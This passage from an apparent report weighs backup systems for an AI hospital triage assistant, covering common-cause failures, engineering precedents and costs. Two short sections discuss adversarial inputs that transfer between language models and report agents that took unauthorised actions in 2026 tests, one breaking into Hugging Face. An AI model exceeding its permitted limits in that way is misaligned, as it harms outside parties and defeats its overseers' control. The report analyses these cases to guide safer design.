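The bill is not law. On 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *First Take*, a note by the consultancy Gartner for heads of enterprise architecture, treats disruption to suppliers' models as highly probable and advises companies to make sure they can switch. The forecast seems too confident if it rests on a bill in committee, but the advice suits the bill, because an order would go to one company. Governments can also restrict models without this bill. In June 2026,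 US Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A rule prohibiting a particular use of AI would be worse for twins than an order against one company. If a health regulator prohibited language models in emergency triage, the primary and any language model serving as its backup would have to be withdrawn at the same time, however different their makers and training were.

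### Deliberate attacks

The joint failure rates in the earlier sections are averages over the cases a system normally receives, but an attacker can choose which cases to submit. Suppose both triage systems are wrong on the same 47 of every 10,000 patients. Someone who discovers how to produce one of those 47 cases can submit it repeatedly, and both systems might be wrong nearly every time. Even people with no hacking skill who want to be seen sooner could learn and share wording that raises the urgency rating.

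An attack on one model often works on others, probably for some of the reasons already described, such as similar training text and feedback. Zou, Wang and colleagues developed inputs against openly available models and then tried them on commercial models they could not inspect (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). The best combination worked on GPT-3.5 more than 80% of the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. These are old models and the rates will have changed, but the gap between them is a good reason to test a particular pair of models rather than assume that attacks will or won't transfer.

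How the hospital uses its backup also affects the risk. If staff switch to the backup after an attack on the primary, the attacker can try the same input again. If both systems rate every patient and a nurse checks any disagreement, the attacker needs an input that misleads both in the same way. This helps when attacks transfer poorly between the models, but it does little against an input that misleads both in the same way.

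Two systems that retrieve the same evidence are easier to attack together, because an attacker can reach both by altering one shared guideline. Separate sources help if they really are separate. He and Yu warn that false records of where evidence came from can make a panel look safer than it is, and that an organisation facing attackers needs a way to verify those records.

### Unauthorised actions in tests

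Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, which suggests that rival companies' models can share a tendency to exceed their permitted limits while pursuing a task. Some of the similarity may come from the tests. In the OpenAI case, an agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that, in OpenAI's words quoted by Broadband Breakfast, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". If several companies tell agents to hack and fail to isolate them properly, similar incidents are likely even if the models have little else in common. Poor isolation explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not fully why it attacked one. Running all the companies' models through the same properly isolated tests, with explicit limits and both hacking and ordinary office tasks, would help to show how much of the similarity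 comes from the models and how much from the tests. Until then, the incidents are a good reason for an organisation to check a backup agent for this behaviour, though they don't reliably show how often it would occur in normal use.

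## Backups built to differ, including simpler systems and people

A hospital that knows which causes could disable or mislead both of its triage systems can look for a backup that those causes wouldn't affect, rather than buy a second company's model and hope it fails on different patients. Salako and Strigini call the deliberate approach "forcing" diversity. They point out that any two development projects differ somewhat, but that this alone is no reason to expect especially few joint failures.

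The hospital could take the causes described in the previous section one at a time:

| Common cause | Does another company's model avoid it? | A backup chosen to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes or gaps in web text | Often not | A scoring rule based on vital signs |
| A nurse's typing error | No | A system that reads the monitor directly |
| An outage at a shared cloud host | Only if it runs elsewhere | A program on the hospital's own computer |
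| A ban on language models in triage | No | A simpler program, or nurses |
| Wrong triage rules | No | Doctors who judge patients without the rules |

No backup in the last column avoids all five causes, and the exercise can't cover a cause that nobody has thought of.

An older version of the primary is a cheap way to get a backup that differs from it. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a review for the UK Ministry of Defence, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) accept this if the newer version only improved performance, but advise against it if the newer version fixed a safety problem, because the backup would still have that problem.

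### The Space Shuttle's backup flight software

Four computers with identical software flew the Space Shuttle, and a fifth did less important work. The original design had no backup for a software fault that affected all four. Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel called this an unnecessary risk. The synchronisation between the computers was complex, and the pilots had no direct manual control to fall back on.

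In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price describe three options that NASA considered:

1. Add more redundancy inside the primary software. The designers believed they were already doing everything practical.
2. Have an isolated team write a second full version. NASA thought this too costly, and much of the work would have duplicated functions that a backup didn't need.
3. Have a partly separate team write a backup with fewer functions. NASA chose this.

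NASA rejected the second option, which this report would call a twin. The backup ran on the fifth computer, and a different contractor in another place wrote its software. NASA's *Data Processing* explains that the primary handled virtually all mission functions, while the backup covered only critical phases such as ascent and return. For the first orbital flight, the primary had more than 400,000 words of code (a word is a unit of computer memory), and the backup had almost 100,000.

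NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* adds the condition that the backup must not make the primary less reliable. The designers therefore let no software-generated data pass from the backup to the primary. The backup needed some data from the primary to stay in step, and it compared the copies from the four computers, took a vote and checked that the result was reasonable. The crew decided when to switch.

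The two systems still had a lot in common. They ran on the same type of computer, used the same sensors and shared many requirements. To save money, the backup team also reused the primary's test data. In one test the two systems' results matched closely, but Chevers reports that both were wrong. The error would not have mattered much in flight, but the backup team did some of its own analysis after that.

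The crew would switch to the backup only after a massive failure, when the Shuttle might already be in an abnormal position. Few of the borrowed tests started from such a position, so the team devised about 100 extra situations and combined them into 37 test runs. A hospital could similarly test its backup with a full waiting room and half-finished records, because the backup would have to take over in those conditions.

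NASA had intended to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because reports of errors in the primary software were declining only gradually and further changes were likely to add new ones. When Chevers wrote, no crew had needed the backup, and NASA had dropped a plan to try it in orbit. The Shuttle is therefore a good example of how to design a backup that differs from the primary system, but it provides little evidence of how well one works in an emergency.

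Ashmore and colleagues describe the Airbus A320's two types of flight-control computer, which have different processors, manufacturers and software. Any one computer can control the aircraft. Once in the first 1.5 million flight hours, an air-conditioning failure combined with a batch of parts that could not stand the heat disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over. Airbus treated the differences as an extra precaution and did not accept lower-quality software because of them.

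### What US nuclear regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers most digital safety systems too complex to test fully. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells its staff how to review the risk that one hidden design defect will disable several systems at once. The document is guidance, not a regulation, but it applies a policy that the Commission approved in 2023. A company that wants to install a digital safety system must:

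1. Assess how a common-cause failure could affect the plant, in more depth for riskier systems.
2. Analyse each such failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-based method or both.
3. Show that it can prevent the failure or limit the effects, or that the failure adds little risk. Otherwise, it must provide a "diverse means", which is another way to protect the plant that the same defect is unlikely to affect.
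4. Give operators separate displays and controls for starting the most important safety functions by hand, such as cooling the reactor core. The company can propose another approach if it is equally safe.

A diverse backup can perform a different function from the system it replaces. The hospital could have a senior doctor at the entrance treat the sickest patients immediately, instead of finding another way to rank everyone.

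The company also has to document why the same defect is unlikely to affect both. If it relies on differences within the digital system, the different parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure would stop the safety function, or maintenance tools that could disable both. By this standard, even if the hospital showed that two companies made its models, it would still have to check, for example, whether its engineers use one program to update the instructions of both.

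Testing can replace diversity only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This may be feasible for a very simple device, but not for a language model that reads free text. NRC mentions one published method of calculating how diverse two systems are, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification.

Even under this policy, both systems may send commands to the same equipment through a shared module that decides which command has priority. The guidance concerns hidden design defects, so a mistake in the plant's safety analysis could still mislead the designers of both systems. Since 2023, a company can also omit the diverse automatic system if it shows that the risk is small enough.

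### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

In the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the backup is much simpler than the primary. A complex controller normally runs the system, even if nobody can verify it completely. A simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly stands by as the backup. A small program called the decision module chooses between them.

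The switching rule depends on two sets of states. A state is safe if nothing unacceptable has happened, such as a train passing a red signal. A safe state is also recoverable if the simple controller, taking over at that moment, could keep the system safe from then on. The rule is:

*Let the complex controller act only if the system is certain to be in a recoverable state at the next check, without leaving the safe states before then. Otherwise, switch to the simple controller.*

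Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a red signal, and the simple controller only applies the brakes, which slow the train by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² ÷ 2 = 200 metres. If the decision module checks every half-second, it must also allow for the train speeding up between checks. If the complex controller accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared, the most this train can manage, the train would cover about 10 metres before the next check and then need about 205 metres to stop. The module must therefore brake when the signal is less than about 215 metres away.

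This works because the train starts in a recoverable state and every permitted step ends in another one. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could be an AI model with undiscovered defects. However, the decision module must be correct and receive accurate measurements. If the speedometer reads too low, the module may brake too late.

The design also requires safe behaviour to be simpler to define than good behaviour. For a train, good behaviour includes punctuality, comfort and low energy use, while safe behaviour here means stopping before the signal.

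A spacecraft's backup can be simpler when it has less to do. Before the Shuttle, spacecraft could return safely by parachuting into the ocean near the recovery forces, so simple backups with severely reduced performance were enough, according to NASA's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*. The Shuttle had to land precisely on a runway without engine power. The backup software for its early landing tests initially had only to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out, and it took up about 12,000 words. The orbital version grew to almost 100,000 words, largely because it also had to navigate.

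Triage has no safe default comparable to applying the brakes. Suppose 20 patients are waiting, one of them is having a heart attack, and the doctors can see five an hour. If the default is to rate everyone as urgent, and the doctors then see patients in random order, the patient with the heart attack will wait about two hours on average. Diagnosis has no safe default either, since a default of "heart attack" would expose healthy people to unnecessary treatment and a default of "nothing serious" would send sick people home. Referring every patient to a doctor may be safe if there are enough doctors, but that makes the doctors the backup.

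The decision module would also have trouble, because it has to recognise a dangerous answer without having the right one to compare it with. In a related method called recovery blocks, a test checks a program's output, and if the output fails, the computer returns to its earlier state and tries another program. This method has the same weakness, because a wrong answer that passes the test is accepted. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment with naval command software in which recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures.

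A simple check can cover part of triage. For instance, the hospital could prevent its assistant from giving a low urgency rating to anyone with dangerously low blood pressure. This would catch some serious mistakes whatever their cause, but it would not help the man with jaw pain, nausea and normal vital signs.

### Layered fallbacks for a fraud model

Some machine-learning systems use several backups, each needing less than the one before. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe one at Trustly, a payments company where they work. Its main model estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, using data from the customer's bank. The system has three layers of fallback:

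1. If a bank fails to supply some of the data, a model that never used those data takes over.
2. If the main model doesn't answer in time, the system decides whether to try it again or use another available model. The decision takes into account the payment, the time left and the chance of another failure.
3. If none of these models is available, a small model built into the payment application makes the estimate.

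Retries can leave no time to try another model. If the whole decision must take no more than 300 milliseconds and each attempt can last 100, the first attempt and two retries can use up the full 300. The company can avoid this by running a fallback alongside the main model, but it then pays for computation that it usually throws away. Polleti and colleagues suggest doing this only for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

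The company measured how well each model separates fraudulent from legitimate payments. The worst model in the first layer scored about 9% below the main model, and the small built-in model scored 58% below it. Fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model. These are the company's own figures, but measuring the loss in performance before an outage is good practice for any organisation with a degraded mode.

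The number of possible fallbacks grows quickly with the number of data groups. With three groups there are six ways to lose some but not all of them, and with ten there are 1,022. Polleti and colleagues give a factorial formula for this number, which is right for two or three groups but not for more. They recommend dropping a fallback if another model that needs less data performs equally well.

These layers protect mainly against outages and missing data. Polleti and colleagues don't report how often the fallbacks miss the same frauds as the main model. If all the models learned from the same wrongly labelled payments, they could share a defect.

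### People as the backup

People can be very different from the system they replace. In June 2020, the three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it landed in Taipei, and the automatic brakes stopped working. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without a similar problem. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 9 metres before the end of the runway. They could do so because they were in their seats, knew how to brake and had pedals that still worked.

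Regular use of AI may weaken the second of these conditions. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths. The researchers looked only at examinations without the tool and compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results for 19 experienced doctors:

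| | Three months before AI | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

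A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
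|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the experienced group was small, and the interval still includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, not much smaller than the Polish one. The tool also didn't help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations after the tool was removed, and one did only 14.

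*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, though the study included only six. Together, these studies make loss of skill a plausible risk but don't establish it as a rule. Looking for growths on a screen is also quite different from questioning a patient at a triage desk. The hospital would learn more by having nurses work some shifts without the assistant and checking their ratings afterwards.

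A manual fallback needs staffing and practice as well as skill, so Shelby doesn't count one that exists only on paper. If an organisation has let its manual process disappear, he calls the fallback "fictional" and says the organisation should treat the AI system as irreducible, even if its records still list a fallback.

In one of his examples, a company with an AI assistant for customer service is tempted to cut the call centre that serves as its backup, much like a hospital that cuts its triage nurses. In another, a bank replaces its rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and retires the old program. It could have kept the rules up to date as a simpler backup.

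Shelby's examples are invented, and he offers no data on how many fallbacks are fictional. His argument is still convincing, because the staffing condition is partly arithmetic. Suppose 30 patients arrive each hour, and a nurse can triage 15 an hour with the assistant but only 10 without it. Two nurses are enough on a normal day. Without the assistant, the queue grows by 10 patients an hour, and after three hours 30 people are waiting for triage. The hospital would need a third nurse, even if the first two were excellent and well practised.

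For this reason, Shelby wants organisations to test fallbacks by using them. The NRC similarly lets a plant count on its operators only if it has validated that they can act reliably in the time available. The operators' controls should also connect beyond the point where the digital failure could block them. A triage nurse who can see patients' records only through the failed assistant would not meet this standard.

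### Greater difference usually means less coverage

The more a backup differs from the primary, the less of the function it usually covers. Another company's language model can attempt everything the triage assistant does, but it may have many of the same defects. A rule based on vital signs avoids most of those defects because it does much less. The A320 also has a mechanical backup that needs no flight-control computer, but it controls only pitch and yaw.

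Trained staff are a partial exception, since they can perform the whole function, though usually more slowly. Reduced coverage also makes a backup easier to check. NASA's first Shuttle backup was small enough for a team of fewer than 50 people to understand and test intensively, which was much harder with the orbital version.

The hospital can ease the trade-off by identifying which part of triage can't wait. In the first fifteen minutes of an outage, staff mainly need to find the patients who could die without immediate care. A vital-signs rule and an experienced nurse could do much of this, even if they rank the other patients poorly. If the outage lasts a month, poor ranking becomes a serious problem, and another company's model may be worth using even though it is more similar to the primary. By then, staff would have had time to test it for the defect that led to the primary's withdrawal.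 The hospital may therefore do better with a very different backup for the first hours and a more capable one for later than with one backup for both.

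## What a permanent twin costs and the faults it adds

If its main model is withdrawn for weeks, the hospital may still want a second model that can do all of triage. It would pay for this twin every year, even if no one ever switched to it. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) write in *Galápagos* that the cost of developing several versions of a program rises at least in proportion to their number, and that the software that runs them together costs extra. The hospital wouldn't have to develop the second model, but it would have to approve, connect, test and staff it.

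### The yearly bill

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. Chen lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If 30 patients arrive each hour and each one takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, sending every patient's details to the twin costs about 2.75 cents a patient, or $7,200 a year. Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs, says that faster and more consistent service costs twice the standard rate on some recent models.

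Paying per request, however, reserves no capacity. According to Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput billing and cost management (classic)*, customers who want guaranteed capacity pay for it by the hour whether or not they use it. They can't pause it, and if they give it up, they may not get it back. *Azure OpenAI PTU vs PAYG*, a third-party guide, claims that 15 units of this capacity for GPT-5 cost $10,800 a month at the hourly price but $3,315 a month with a one-year commitment, or about $40,000 a year. Microsoft warns that the commitment only provides a discount and doesn't guarantee capacity, so a hospital that buys it still has to keep the twin running.

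The discount covers any supported model of the same deployment type in the same region, including models from different makers. This makes it cheap to put the twin on the same cloud as the primary, where one outage could disable both.

The cost of approval is harder to estimate. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) lists the steps a bank must take before it can test a model on its own data: security assessment, checks on the supplier, data-handling agreements and access controls. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, gives no dollar figures. Hudson also argues for using public benchmarks to screen models, and so has a reason to stress these costs, but a hospital would have to take much the same steps.

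Running tests is cheap. Chen spent about $270 on the reported experiments with 67 models, and about $560 including abandoned runs. Establishing the right answers is the expensive part. If three doctors each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 patient records, the work takes 150 hours. Hudson adds that an organisation must keep renewing its tests as its work changes, and that people often underestimate this cost at the start.

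The budget below is invented, apart from the claimed price of computing:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Reserved computing | $40,000 |
| Supplier and security approval | $50,000 |
| Separate prompts, tool connections and the switch | $150,000 |
| Test set: 150 hours of doctors' time at $150 | $22,500 |
| Revalidation: six times at $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Switchover drills: twelve at $5,000 | $60,000 |
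| Engineers on call | $300,000 |
| Total | $862,500 |

Computing is less than 5% of this total, so cheaper models alone would hardly reduce it. A hospital with its own engineers might pay much less for some items.

### Why the hospital has to keep paying for tests

Revalidation means repeating a system's tests and approvals after the system or its task changes. If the hospital shows in January that its twin is as good as its primary, the result applies only to those two versions and January's triage rules. If the two models and the rules each change twice a year, the hospital needs the six revalidations in the budget, because each change could leave the twin unable to do what the primary now does.

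The hospital can't avoid these changes by refusing updates, because requests to a model fail once Anthropic retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Two notices in 2025 gave customers about six months, but all five between December 2025 and September 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic set retirement dates in 2026 for eight models. One of them, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025, lasted exactly a year.

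New models also arrive quickly. Hudson counts 288 from 25 organisations between January 2022 and June 2026, with the pace increasing markedly from 2024. The hospital can ignore most of them, but its two suppliers will eventually retire the versions it uses.

If the supplier gives two months' notice and approval of the replacement takes four, the hospital has no approved twin for two months. It can avoid the gap by testing the replacement before the notice arrives, but it then risks paying to approve a model it never uses.

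An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would remove one source of change, because its maker can't retire a copy that runs on the hospital's own computers. Renting the model from a host gives less protection. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice before it removes a model, but the hospital could then move the model elsewhere. A frozen twin also falls behind as the primary improves. If nurses come to rely on something that only the newer model can do, the twin no longer covers the whole function.

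### When a twin is worth its cost

The yearly value of a twin is roughly:

*losses of the primary per year × days lost each time × harm per day × share of the function the twin covers × chance that the same cause has not hit the twin*

The twin pays for itself if the harm it prevents each year exceeds its yearly cost. Suppose the hospital loses its primary once every two years, for 18 days each time, and each day causes $200,000 of harm. The twin covers 80% of the primary's function, and there is a 70% chance that it still works after whatever disabled the primary. These numbers are all invented. The twin's value is then 0.5 × 18 × $200,000 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about $1.0 million a year, slightly more than its cost of $862,500.

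A perfect twin that never failed together with the primary would be worth $1.8 million. The last two factors therefore remove 44% of the value, and modest changes in either can reverse the decision:

| Share of the function covered | 90% chance of being spared | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1.62m | $1.26m | $0.90m | $0.54m |
| 80% | $1.30m | $1.01m | $0.72m | $0.43m |
| 50% | $0.81m | $0.63m | $0.45m | $0.27m |

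If the twin costs $862,500, it saves more than that in only five of the twelve combinations. The chance that the backup is spared the primary's failure is also the hardest number to estimate. For an outage, the hospital can compare the two suppliers' hosts and networks. For a defect, 70% may be too optimistic, since on Chen's exam questions a backup repeated about half of the primary's errors.

The hospital should calculate separately for each kind of loss and add the results. A defect adds nothing to the total until somebody notices it. Six outages a year of six hours each, with 80% coverage and a 90% chance that the twin still works, would add 6 × 0.25 × $200,000 × 0.8 × 0.9, or $216,000.

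"Harm per day" must also mean the harm that remains after the hospital has used its cheaper backups. If nurses and a vital-signs rule can prevent three quarters of the $200,000 in daily harm, the twin can save at most $50,000 a day. Its value in the main example then falls to about $250,000, far below its cost. Ignoring the cheaper backups is probably the easiest mistake to make with the rule, because people naturally compare the twin with having no backup.

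### Rare, very large harms

Averages are less useful for a loss that might happen once in 200 years but would cause $500 million of harm. With the same last two factors, a twin is worth $1.4 million a year against this loss. But nobody can measure such a rate reliably. If the true rate is once in 50 years, the twin is worth $5.6 million a year, and if it is once in 2,000 years, $140,000.

A hospital that could not survive the loss may reasonably pay more than the average would justify, as people do for insurance. But the twin helps only if it still works in the disaster, and the most harmful events may be the ones most likely to disable both systems. If the chance of being spared is 20% instead of 70%, the $1.4 million falls to $400,000.

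Another response is to rely less on the system. In Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, the investor Warren Buffett describes avoiding any activity with even a remote chance of leading to a consequence his company couldn't tolerate. The hospital could likewise let the assistant suggest urgency levels but never let it send a patient home.

### Faults in the switch and in the twin

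Something or someone has to decide when to switch from the primary system to its backup, and this decision can go wrong. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that the mechanism that manages the two has to be as reliable as the most critical task it supports. Engineers can't solve this by duplicating the mechanism, because they would then need another one to choose between the duplicates.

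The system can switch to the backup when nothing is wrong with the primary. If a program checks the primary every minute and wrongly reports a failure once in 100,000 checks, it will cause about five false switches a year, ten times the number of real losses in the example. The hospital could require three failed checks in a row, which would remove most isolated false alarms and use only two of the ten minutes it has to start the backup.

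A switch can also miss a kind of failure its designers didn't expect. Downer describes a Boeing 777 that suddenly pitched upwards near Perth, Australia, in 2005. One of its accelerometers had failed. There was a backup, but the designers had assumed a broken unit would produce zero volts, and this one produced a high voltage, which the computer mishandled. Similarly, a switch that activates only when the triage assistant stops responding would miss an assistant that was giving wrong answers on time.

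People can make the wrong choice too. After one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 failed in 1989, the pilots shut down the working one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer adds that the pilot disregarded the vibration gauges because they had a reputation for being unreliable. Nurses who see frequent false switches could likewise learn to ignore a genuine warning.

Even a correct switch can cause trouble if the twin handles requests differently:

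- The primary might use 1 for the most urgent patients and the twin might use 5. Every request succeeds, but the sickest patients go to the back of the queue.
- The twin might reject a setting that the primary accepts. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A hospital that set it to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would find that the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, rejects every request.
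- The primary might order a blood test just before it stops responding. A twin with no record of the order would then order the test again.

An idle twin can also break without anyone noticing. Downer cites the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a second slide that the aircraft rarely used. US regulators warned in 1995 that this slide could fail silently and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. An AI twin might similarly go unnoticed after its password expires, or after its supplier retires the model and sends the notice to someone who has left the hospital.

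Drills limit how long such a fault lasts. If the twin breaks at random about once a year, and staff find out only when they run a drill, it will be unavailable about 21% of the time with a drill every six months but only 4% with monthly drills. In the example, monthly drills save about $170,000 a year, while the ten extra drills cost $50,000 at $5,000 each.

A twin also gives attackers a second target. It needs its own access to patient records, and a thief has to break into only one of the two systems. If each supplier has a 1% chance of leaking the records in a given year and the leaks are independent, using both almost doubles the risk.

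### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. He described three ways this can happen: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. All three could affect an AI twin, but to different degrees.

Common-mode error occurs when an added component creates a new way to disable everything. Aircraft engines are the standard example, because an extra engine can keep the aircraft flying but can also explode. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that needs only one working engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the chance of disaster is the chance of at least one explosion plus the chance that every engine fails quietly,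 or 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ:

| Engines | Explosion | All fail quietly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | less than 0.01% | 3.9% |

Two engines are the safest choice here, and Boeing reached the same conclusion for its 777 using very different probabilities.

The calculation is less worrying for an AI twin than it may appear, because a second system makes total failure more likely only if more than about half of failures also disable the other system. If failures are rare and a share d of them spread in this way, they disable both systems about 2d times as often as a single system would fail. In Farnam Street's extracts, Sagan assumes that d is 40% for engines. On that assumption, if engine failures are rare, two engines are about 20% safer than one, while three are about 20% more dangerous.

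The hospital can keep d low by preventing the twin from locking or overwriting records the primary needs, much as NASA kept the Shuttle's backup from interfering with its primary. It should also avoid changing both systems at once. Downer mentions a Lockheed L-1011 whose engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the seals off all three. An engineer would make a similar mistake by pasting a faulty prompt into both triage systems on the same afternoon.

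The argument against adding a third system is stronger, and the benefit is smaller. Chen gives a formula for averaging the answers of k equally good models whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. Adding one more model reduces the variance of the average by σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (k(k + 1)). The second model removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, the third a sixth and the fourth a twelfth. The price of another model doesn't fall in the same way. The formula applies to models that work together, not to one on standby.

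Social shirking occurs when people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Two AI models that don't know about each other can't do this, but it can happen among the people who use or maintain them. A nurse who sees that both systems gave the same rating may stop checking it, and each supplier's engineers may leave a difficult fault for the other supplier's engineers to fix.

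Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends on how strong this effect is, for which no public data existed. Sagan's model starts with a guard who is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

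| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The models give completely different results for six guards, but in all of them two guards do better than one. For two people checking triage ratings to do worse than one, each would have to start catching less than 50% of the mistakes. A smaller drop would be enough if they tended to overlook the same mistakes. For example, if the second person catches only a quarter of what the first misses, two do worse than one once each catches less than 67%.

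Another problem Bunn raises is more likely to affect the hospital. An organisation may add guards by making the existing ones work longer hours. If the same few engineers have to look after a twin as well, both systems could get worse. Bunn suggests measuring such effects with exercises. The hospital could insert wrong ratings during a drill and see whether nurses catch fewer of them when the screen shows that a second system agrees.

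Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. According to the extracts on Farnam Street, four managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first did not, but the cold had affected both rings. Others blame the decision on pressure to launch or on NASA's habit of accepting known risks, so this case alone doesn't prove that backups lead people to take greater risks.

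It is still the most serious of Sagan's concerns for an AI twin, because a small change in behaviour can cancel the benefit. The twin in the example does not prevent 44% of the primary's losses. After paying for it, the hospital is worse off if more relaxed care increases those losses by just 18%, from 0.5 to 0.59 a year. Managers could easily cause this by delaying a repair, cutting triage nurses or using the assistant for patients it hasn't been tested on.

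Confidence in redundancy can also leave people unprepared. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. Downer reports that the industry thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash. Staff at a hospital with a twin still need to practise working without either system.

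*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated managers adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a hospital.

### Benefits the rule leaves out

A twin can be useful even when the primary is working. If both systems rate every patient, a change in how often they disagree can reveal that one of them has drifted. In the earlier example, each system is wrong on 2% of patients and both are wrong on 0.47%, so exactly one is wrong on about 3.1%. With 720 patients a day, that is about 22 disagreements, give or take five. If an update to one model raises the disagreement rate to 5%, there will be about 36, which staff could notice within a day. The comparison can't detect a change that affects both systems in the same way. A cheaper method is to run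 the primary on the same test cases every night, though this would miss a problem with patients unlike those in the test.

A ready twin may also give the hospital bargaining power, because a supplier has more reason to offer a good price or longer notice to a customer who can leave next week than to one who needs a year. This advantage is hard to quantify, and it disappears if the contract for the twin requires the hospital to keep both.

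Some of the costs are falling. In an earlier announcement, Microsoft priced reserved capacity at $2 per unit per hour and offered GPT-4o only in multiples of 50 units. The smallest deployment therefore cost $876,000 a year at the hourly rate. The 15 units of GPT-5 mentioned earlier would cost about $131,000 a year at the hourly price claimed for 2026. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a unit handles different amounts of work with different models, but few hospitals could have considered the older price.

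Language models can also reduce the work of building a second version. The *Galápagos* tool used a model to rewrite 30 functions from real programs and produced 234 variants that a checking program proved equivalent to the originals, 126 of which were still distinct after compilation. The checks were essential because the model sometimes wrote incorrect code. Nobody can prove in this way that two triage assistants will treat every patient's description alike, so the hospital would still need doctors to judge test cases.

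### Hot, cold and shared reserves

A cold twin is much cheaper, because the hospital has a contract and tested prompts but no running system. Suppose it costs $180,000 a year and takes five days to start. In an 18-day withdrawal, it would cover the last 13 days and provide 13/18 of the hot twin's value, or about $730,000, for roughly a fifth of the cost. It would not help in a six-hour outage, when the hospital would rely on nurses and the vital-signs rule.

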